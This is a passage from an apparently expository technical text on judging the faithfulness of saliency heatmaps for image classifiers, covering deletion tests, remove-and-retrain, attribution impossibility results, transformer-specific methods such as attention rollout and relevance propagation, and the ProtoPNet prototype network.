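The result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this even for linear models. For example, a linear model might have two features with weights 1 and 3 and values 5 and 1. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 5 for the first and 3 for the second, so the first seems more important. Adding the same amount of noise to either feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the second seems three times as important. The best methods for a linear model are gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE when features are set to zero, and plain gradients and SmoothGrad when noise is added.

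Picard and colleagues found similar reversals in deletion tests of more than 15 methods on ResNet-50. Insertion tests gave a steadier ranking, but for a bad reason: methods score well mainly by quickly making the image look normal again. These tests start from an image made entirely of filler, and about 80% of the score comes from steps at which the image is still unlike anything in the training data. With most fillers, the network confidently predicted some class even when the image contained nothing else. None of the usual fillers both removed information well and kept the image natural.

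An attribution method's score on a single image is less reliable than its average over many images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, checked whether tests that score saliency maps rank four attribution methods and an edge detector in the same order from image to image. They found that the rankings can be inconsistent, and that different versions of the test did not measure the same thing. The method that scores best on average may therefore give a worse map than another method for a particular image.

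Even a reliable score gives little information about how the network works internally. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a high insertion score shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the answer in the tested sequence of partial images. The network may process those images differently from the whole photograph.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A network's score may fall after deletion because evidence is missing or because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for remove and retrain, to distinguish these causes. ROAR computes a heatmap for every image in the dataset, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with pixels removed, a fall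 in accuracy means that those pixels carried information. The researchers repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels, so ROAR requires a lot of computation.

Some popular methods did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues did much better.

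But ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network recognises albatrosses by the beak alone, although the wings would be just as informative. A faithful map highlights the beak. Once the beaks are removed, the new network learns to use the wings and its accuracy stays high, so the map gets a poor ROAR score. The retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes. For example, a gap shaped like an albatross can reveal the class.

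ROAD, short for remove and debias, was designed to avoid retraining the network and leaking information through the outline of the removed pixels. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This hides the outline and keeps the image closer to the training data, so the original network can classify it.

Both tests favour blurry heatmaps, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), probably because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, blurring another method's maps raised its score to the level of Grad-CAM's. The poor result for integrated gradients may therefore be partly due to its scattered maps, and not only to a failure to find the important regions.

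### One set of heatmaps, several verdicts

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much the settings matter in a medical case. The study used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The dataset had 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three methods and a random order. Gradient attention rollout, a method for transformers, combines attention weights with gradients.

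| Method | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black fill, no method is clearly better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. Attention masking needs no fill because it excludes the deleted patches from the transformer's calculations. With masking, all three methods differ clearly from a random order. The order of the top two methods also changes with the fill, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

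The choice of target class can change which method scores better. Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, whereas a map of the last layer's attention is the same for all classes. With attention masking, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and last-layer attention scored 0.407, where lower is better. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer, its score worsened to 0.475, so attention did better. It also matters whether the test tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct one, because the two often differ for this network, which was only 57% accurate.

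The study lists the size of the deleted patches as another sensitive setting but does not test different sizes. Large patches hide fine differences between heatmaps, which would favor a coarse method such as Grad-CAM. Tomsett and colleagues deleted single pixels because using any larger patch means assuming something about the size of the features that matter.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

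Some common uses of integrated gradients and SHAP fail whatever fill is chosen. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature of the present input, such as whether the albatross score would rise if a pixel were slightly brighter.

Take a network $f(x) = x$ with a single input, and a second network

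$$g(x) = 2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75)$$

The baseline is $x = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But $g$ peaks at $x = 0.75$ and then falls. At the input, a small increase in $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, and the user cannot tell from the attribution which network they have.

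This also works for networks with thousands of inputs because of linearity, which here means that if a network adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some network has both, because the function can take whatever shape between the baseline and the input produces that value.

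The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as a black image normally does. It also assumes that the class of possible networks includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks of ordinary size does.

"No better than random guessing" has an exact meaning in the theorem. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the network has a certain behaviour. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in a network that has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out in a network that does not. Both refer to the worst case among all the networks considered. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "yes" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$. The theorem states that for complete and linear methods

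$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no way of reading the attribution improves on this guess. The plain gradient escapes if the neighbourhood is small enough, because it depends only on the function near the input. Integrated gradients avoid saturation by including the whole path from the baseline, and for questions about small changes this is exactly what makes them unreliable.

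Because a worst case might never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For random curves of the form $ax^n - x$, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained networks on eight real datasets and tested how well attributions predict whether increasing a feature raises the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

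The image experiment treated single pixels as features, and few people ask about a single pixel in a heatmap. However, the proof also applies to groups of features. The attributions still correctly divide the difference between two scores, as they are defined to do, but a positive attribution does not guarantee that more of the feature would raise the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the network directly. To find out whether a classifier relies on a watermark in X-rays, a user can change the watermark in many ways, keep everything else the same and record the outputs. In their experiments, they used the network's outputs at 20 evenly spaced values of a feature as the ground truth for judging attribution methods. Direct tests do better because they measure the quantity in question, whereas an attribution method reduces the network's behaviour to one number per feature before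 the user has specified a question. However, direct tests require a specific question and a realistic way to alter the image. A heatmap may still help the user find that question.

### Correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature, not that attributions add up to the output.

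Suppose income and debt ratio are so closely related that a credit model can use either. One training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on debt ratio. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and second for the other, so it is not stable. The only way to avoid this is to report a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

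The proof is correct and computer-checked, but it has little bearing on heatmaps. It concerns the overall importance of features across a dataset, mostly for tabular data, whereas a heatmap explains one output of one network. If retraining changes what the network relies on, a faithful heatmap ought to change too. An average over 25 networks describes the training procedure, so a patient would learn little from it about the particular network that processed their scan. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is about what users can infer from methods that have both properties, such as integrated gradients.

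### Fragile maps and smoother networks

A heatmap can also change when the network's answer does not. Kokhlikyan and colleagues cite work in which nearly invisible changes to an image altered its heatmap, and several groups have shown that someone can do this deliberately without changing the prediction. The likely cause is the same sharp fluctuation of the gradient that makes plain gradient maps noisy. A heatmap is therefore weak evidence when whoever supplied the image has an interest in how the explanation looks.

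Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on this instability for a network with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient map $\phi$ changes by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |H''(z)| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The second derivative $H''$ measures how sharply the function bends, so a smoother function has saliency maps that change less as the input changes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues earlier replaced ReLU with Softplus, a similar function without the kink, and found that attributions then matched the network's response to small disturbances more closely.

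Bhusal and colleagues instead used adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even for images altered to mislead it. They also tried adding a block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the class scores, so lower is better.

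| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Concentration, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Concentration, ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated, and more stable when the image contained random noise. But relative to the class scores the maps became less stable, and blurring only partly reversed this. By this measure, the ordinary networks still had the most stable maps on both datasets and for integrated gradients. Participants in a 65-person study found the maps from the blurred networks more trustworthy, which is a result about plausibility. Accuracy on ImageNette fell by almost 30 percentage points. Retraining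 also produces a different network, so it cannot improve the heatmaps of a classifier that a hospital already uses.

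## Why does a method that works on one architecture fail on another?

Every heatmap method relies on certain parts of a network, such as feature maps, ReLUs or attention matrices. If a network lacks them, the method cannot run. If a network has them but uses them differently, the method still produces a heatmap, which makes it harder to notice that the heatmap may be wrong.

The table shows what each method needs and whether each of three networks has it. ViT-B/16 is the base vision transformer described earlier. Swin is a later transformer that restricts attention to small windows and merges neighbouring patches between its stages. It has no class token. Like ResNet-50, it computes the class scores from the average of its final 7 by 7 grid.

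| Method | What the network must have | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Average pooling, then one linear layer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | A spatial feature map that feeds the score | Yes | At an earlier layer | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLUs | Yes | No | No |
| Relevance propagation | A rule for every type of layer | Yes | With extra rules | With extra rules |
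| Attention rollout | Attention matrices that link all patches to a class token | No | Yes | No |
| Plain and integrated gradients | Differentiability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion, LIME, RISE | Outputs only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" in the table means only that the method produces a heatmap, which may not be faithful. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass only at ReLUs. Vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so the method returns the plain gradient. Gradients exist for every network in the table, but *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that attention heads and layer normalisation, which rescales each token, make gradient explanations of transformers unreliable.

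### Why Grad-CAM can come out blank on a vision transformer

ViT-B/16 computes the class score from the class token alone. Let $z_{\text{cls}}$ be the class token after the last layer and $z_1, \dots, z_{196}$ the patch tokens. Leaving out a final normalisation of each token,

$$S_c = b_c + w^c \cdot z_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \ \text{ for every patch } i$$

Grad-CAM's weights are averages of these gradients, so the weights are all zero and the heatmap is blank. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out this problem in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*.

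The usual solution is to apply Grad-CAM at the start of the last layer, before its attention step. Changing a patch token there changes the class token, so the gradients are no longer zero. The 196 patch tokens form a 14 by 14 grid, and each of their 768 entries, taken across the grid, serves as one feature map.

The heatmap is then no longer blank, but it may still be inaccurate. Suppose the last layer has one attention head, and treat its attention weights as fixed. Patch $i$ then adds $a_i\, u \cdot x_i$ to the score, where $x_i$ is its token, $a_i$ is the class token's attention weight for it, and $u$ is a vector shared by all patches. The gradient at patch $i$ is $a_i u$. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to $\bar{a} u$ and gives the patch a heat of $\bar{a}\, u \cdot x_i$, which replaces the patch's own attention weight with the average. If two patches have identical tokens but attention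 weights of 0.30 and 0.01, the first adds 30 times as much to the score as the second, yet both get the same heat. HiResCAM would keep the difference because it multiplies each token by its own gradient.

### Attention rollout

Attention weights seem a natural source for a heatmap, but those of the last layer can mislead, because by then each patch token also holds information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, therefore trace attention back through all the layers. Each layer adds the output of attention to its input, so part of every token passes through unchanged. If $A_\ell$ is the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over its heads, attention rollout computes

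$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad T = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the part that passes through unchanged. The heatmap is the class token's row of $T$, laid out as a grid of patches.

For example, take two layers and three tokens: the class token, a beak patch and a grass patch. In the first layer, the grass token attends only to the beak, and the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the grass token. Going by the second layer's attention alone, all the credit goes to the grass patch. Rollout gives 0.5 to the class token and 0.25 to each patch, because half of the grass token's content came from the beak in the first layer.

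Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's attention. On a larger pretrained sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention.

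Rollout leaves out much of what the network computes. It ignores the value vectors, so a patch with a large attention weight is highlighted even if its value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing. It also ignores the small two-layer networks between the attention steps. It doesn't use the class score, so a photograph of a cat and a dog gets the same heatmap for both classes. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that the method makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the tokens change.

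### Relevance propagation and its rules for attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it backward through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. At a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji} x_i + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

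The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to an output of 8, and that output has a relevance of 4, the inputs get relevances of 3 and 1. Apart from what $\varepsilon$ and the constant $b_j$ absorb, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This property, called conservation, is completeness applied to every layer. Functions with one input and one output, such as ReLU, pass their relevance back unchanged.

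Attention needs further rules. It multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the photograph, so a rule has to divide the relevance between them. The softmax that produces the weights is also non-linear, and each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.

Chefer and colleagues use LRP only to find the relevance $R_{\ell,h}$ of the attention weights in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. They multiply it, entry by entry, by the gradient $G_{\ell,h}$ of the class score with respect to the same weights, set negative products to zero, average over the $H$ heads, and combine the layers as rollout does:

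$$\bar{A}_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} \big(G_{\ell,h} \odot R_{\ell,h}\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar{A}_L \bar{A}_{L-1} \cdots \bar{A}_1$$

The gradient makes the heatmap specific to one class. Chefer and colleagues ran a deletion test on ImageNet that measured the base vision transformer's accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better heatmap. Their method scored 17.0, rollout 20.1 and Grad-CAM 34.1. Their method scored 18.0 using only the last layer, so combining the layers added little. It cannot show evidence against a class, because it discards negative products.

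Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead extend LRP through the whole attention step, all the way to the pixels. For the product $O = AV$ of attention weights and values, each term $A_{ji} V_{ip}$ receives its share of the relevance of $O_{jp}$, and the rule gives half of that share to each factor. For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i \Big(R_i^{\text{out}} - s_i \sum_j R_j^{\text{out}}\Big)$$

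With inputs of 2 and 0, softmax outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If the larger output has a relevance of 1 and the other has none, the inputs get $2(1 - 0.88) = 0.24$ and 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term that belongs to neither input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that part of softmax's output does not come from the inputs, since it gives $1/N$ for each of $N$ inputs even when all of them are zero.

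Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured how much of the total relevance different rules conserve. AttnLRP kept 0.29, while a stricter rule, which treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values, kept 0.82. However, AttnLRP located objects better on a base vision transformer. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, found that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also violate conservation, because they ignore the vectors that encode each patch's position.

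Since every new type of layer needs its own rule, some researchers now write rules for basic operations instead. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of operations that software already records for back-propagation. HiLRP sorts the operations in attention layers into four types: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Each type has one rule, so a new architecture built from these operations needs no new rules.

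HiLRP was a response to a failure that is not visible in the heatmap. A normalisation layer gives the same output for a token and for that token doubled, so the products of gradient and input add up to zero across the layer. A program that uses plain gradients wherever it has no LRP rule can therefore lose all the relevance. On five networks with Swin-like stages or similar designs, Nishankar and colleagues found that total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large. The heatmaps still located objects well, because a map that sums to zero still has a brightest point. Checking the total catches this error, but a correct total is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

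### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested how well results carry over from one architecture to another. They ran 13 methods on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs with eight pretrained networks: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and five other designs that combine attention with a spatial grid. Two of the five, EfficientViT-B1 and the larger B2, use linear attention, which replaces softmax with a formula that takes less compute because it summarises all patches once and reuses the summary for every query.

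The table shows pointing scores for ten of the methods. The score is the share of photographs in which the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random point scores 0.61 because the boxes are large. The last column gives the average time per heatmap.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 27 ms |
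| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 24 ms |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 32 ms |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 21 ms |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 480 ms |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – | 41 ms |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – | 57 ms |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 670 ms |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.5 s |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 11.0 s |

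The ranking of methods on one network poorly predicts their ranking on another. The mean rank correlation over all pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Grad-CAM ranked first on ResNet-50 but did worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. The running times depend on settings such as the number of masks, and small differences between them are not informative. For example, SmoothGrad ran faster than a single plain gradient, even though it averages several gradients.

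Rollout and AttnLRP have scores only for ViT-B/16, because the other networks lack a class token and the AttnLRP software has no rules for their kinds of attention. A standard implementation of LRP did not run on any of the eight networks, including ResNet-50. A method that could work on a network in theory may therefore still lack software that runs on it.

The benchmark's researchers suggest that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT-B2 because linear attention spreads information from the whole photograph into every cell of the feature map, so a cell no longer represents the pixels at its position. They found that the strength of the final activations varied about half as much across cells in EfficientViT as in Swin. HiLRP attributes the failure to a missing feature map, but the benchmark's researchers found a 7 by 7 map like Swin's. Mixing by linear attention can be only part of the explanation,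 since ViT-B/16 also mixes information from the whole photograph and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there. The networks also differ in size, which the benchmark does not separate from architecture.

Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16 for a different reason. Its coefficients are fractions whose denominators combine second and third derivatives of the score. Lerma and Lucas showed that these coefficients stay close to 1/2 in convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues argue that under global attention the terms in the denominator can nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero then magnifies any noise. Their measurements fit this account. They changed each photograph slightly and measured the relative change in its heatmap. On ViT-B/16, the average was 17.2 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.9 for Grad-CAM, but on Swin-B, where attention is local, both averaged about 0.2. A few extreme photographs account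 for most of the 17.2. In a repeat with 100 photographs, the mean was 18.1 and the median only 2.0.

The high pointing scores exaggerate how well these methods locate objects. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of a heatmap's total intensity (its energy) that lay within the object's exact outline, for six gradient and CAM methods. A uniform map would score 0.18. No method averaged more than 0.60 on any network, and Grad-CAM, which had a perfect pointing score on Swin-B, had an energy score of only 0.51 there. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input instead of their mean, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. On EfficientViT-B2, VarGrad scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM scored 0.27.

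HiLRP reached a pointing score of 0.97 on EfficientViT, but a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image also does extremely well on this test without using the network.

Pointing and energy scores mainly measure plausibility. The benchmark's main faithfulness test removed random sets of pixels and correlated the drop in the network's score with the pixels' total attribution. Every average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were no larger than expected by chance. One likely reason is that each set contained only 224 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, too few to change most scores noticeably.

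### The wafer-map audit

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tests faithfulness across architectures with deletion scores, where lower is better. The networks classify defects on silicon wafers from 64-by-64-pixel maps. The audit pairs each network with a method that suits its structure, using attention rollout for ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) and Grad-CAM for a ResNet-18 variant, DenseNet-121 and Swin-Tiny.

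Averaged over three training runs, rollout on ViT-Tiny scored 0.211, while Grad-CAM scored 0.432 on Swin-Tiny, 0.495 on the ResNet-18 variant and 0.525 on DenseNet-121. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate classifier, but the ranking was the same on the 140 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. The next table gives results for one run of each network. It also includes results for a random pixel order, RISE, and a version of the test that blurs pixels instead of setting them to zero.

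| Network and method | Deletion score | Random order | RISE | Deletion score with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 variant, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

Grad-CAM's heatmaps ranked pixels no better than a random order on the two convolutional networks, even though both networks met all its requirements and the gradients were not zero. The RISE scores show that better rankings existed for all four networks, so the difference between rollout and Grad-CAM comes mainly from the methods, not from what the networks learned. But RISE has an advantage in this test because it builds its heatmaps by setting pixels to zero, as the test does.

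Swin-Tiny, a transformer that ends in a spatial grid, served as a control. Its result was closer to those of the convolutional networks than to ViT-Tiny's. The audit concludes that compatibility with Grad-CAM depends on the spatial grid, not on whether the network uses convolutions or attention. This is a sound conclusion about where Grad-CAM can be applied, but Grad-CAM barely beat a random order on Swin-Tiny, so the evidence that it is faithful there is weak. On these small images, Swin-Tiny's final grid has only 2 by 2 cells, while ViT-Tiny has 16 by 16 patches, and the coarse grid alone could explain much of the gap.

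The audit tried other heatmaps for ViT-Tiny. The last layer's attention alone scored 0.367, worse than attention traced through all the layers. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random order. The audit takes this as evidence that reading attention directly is better than using gradients. But it applied Grad-CAM at the last layer, and its example heatmap is blank, which is what zero gradients at the patch tokens would produce. The comparison may show only that Grad-CAM was applied at the wrong layer.

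When the test blurred pixels instead of setting them to zero, the ranking reversed, with the ResNet-18 variant's Grad-CAM heatmaps first and rollout on ViT-Tiny nearly last. Zero stands for the background on a wafer map, so setting pixels to zero removes a defect completely, whereas blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Rollout marks small, scattered spots, so it ranks higher when the test uses zeros than when it uses blur.

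The ranking also changed on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of intact and defective products, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The test again set pixels to zero, and the audit used one training run per network. Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on the ResNet-18 variant, 0.509 on Swin-Tiny and 0.671 on DenseNet-121. Rollout on ViT-Tiny scored worst, at 0.770, although its heatmaps overlapped most with the defects that people had marked. RISE's scores, which had been similar across networks, now ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and RISE beat the paired method only on ViT-Tiny.

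## How does a prototype network classify an image?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built an earlier prototype network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Its prototypes represented whole images, and it needed a second network, a decoder, to draw them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures from photographs like those in CUB. Their own design, ProtoPNet, needs no decoder because each prototype comes from a real patch of a training photograph, which can be shown to the user.

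### From a photograph to 2,000 similarities

Suppose the input is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, cropped to the bird and resized to 224 by 224 pixels. It first passes through the backbone, which consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, pretrained on ImageNet. The backbone outputs a 7 by 7 grid with a feature vector in each of its 49 cells. Two further convolutional layers with 1 by 1 filters then transform each vector separately. The second ends in a sigmoid function, which maps every number to the range from 0 to 1. The resulting vectors have 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on which length worked best in validation.

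Every prototype is a vector of the same length. For CUB, ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in total. The network compares a cell's vector $z$ with a prototype $p_j$ by their squared distance:

$$d^2 = \lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, z \cdot p_j + \lVert p_j \rVert^2$$

An ordinary convolutional layer with the prototype as its filter would compute the product $z \cdot p_j$. The 98,000 comparisons (each of 49 cells with each of 2,000 prototypes) therefore take little more computation than one extra layer.

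The network then converts each distance into a similarity, which is high when the distance is small:

$$s = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The constant $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ keeps the similarity finite when the two vectors are identical.

| Squared distance | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 3.93 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The logarithm makes the similarity rise steeply as a match becomes near-perfect. Reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.02 adds about 3.2 to the similarity, and reducing it from 0.02 to 0 adds another 5.3.

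Each prototype now has a 7 by 7 map of similarities. The network keeps only the largest value:

$$g_j(x) = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

So a prototype of a woodpecker's head contributes one number, taken from the cell that resembles it most, whereas CAM averages over all the cells. A second woodpecker in the photograph would not double the prototype's number. The number also doesn't depend on the cell's position, so the final layer receives no information about whether the head is above the wing.

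### The scoring sheet

The class scores are weighted sums of the 2,000 similarities, with no added constant:

$$S_c = \sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{c,j}\, g_j(x)$$

In the version of their paper published in 2019, Chen and colleagues show the calculation for the woodpecker in a table. It lists the three largest contributions to the score for the correct species and the three largest to the score for a similar species, the red-cockaded woodpecker.

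| Species | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Red-bellied | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Red-bellied | Third | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Red-bellied** | **All prototypes** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| Red-cockaded | Second | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| Red-cockaded | Third | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
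| **Red-cockaded** | **All prototypes** | | | **16.886** |

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the head's similarity of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, and the wing's 4.392 to about 0.012. Both are close matches, but the head contributes 2.7 points more. The red-bellied woodpecker wins by 15.85 points.

A sheet with three rows per species shows only part of each score, 16.9 of the red-bellied woodpecker's 32.7 points and 7.0 of the red-cockaded woodpecker's 16.9. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,000 numbers in a full explanation of one class score, because each of the 2,000 prototypes has a similarity and a weight. Only 20 of these numbers belong to the class's own ten prototypes, and training makes most of the other weights very small.

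The sheet is also useful when the network is wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the network mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler, scoring the prothonotary 18.698 and the Wilson's 15.979. The bird's wing matched two prothonotary prototypes, and its head was more similar to a prothonotary head prototype than to the Wilson's warbler head prototypes. A Grad-CAM heatmap might also have highlighted the head and wing, but it would not have shown which training photographs they resembled.

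Evidence for a class the network rejects can be informative even when the classification is correct. Chen and colleagues also trained a network of this design to classify breast tumours in mammograms. In a malignant case that the network classified correctly, the closest malignant prototypes had a similar pattern of irregular calcium deposits. The closest benign prototype also matched, apparently because it contained a similarly large amount of calcium.

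### Stage one: learning the features and prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, using only species labels and no annotations of parts such as heads or wings. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, so Chen and colleagues added rotated, skewed, distorted and mirrored copies. For the first five passes through the data, they kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained only the two new convolutional layers and the prototypes. They then trained everything except the last layer.

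The weights of the last layer stay fixed during this stage. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If part of a woodpecker photograph is too close to a gull prototype, the woodpecker's score falls, and training has to move that part and the prototype apart.

The quantity that gradient descent minimises has three terms:

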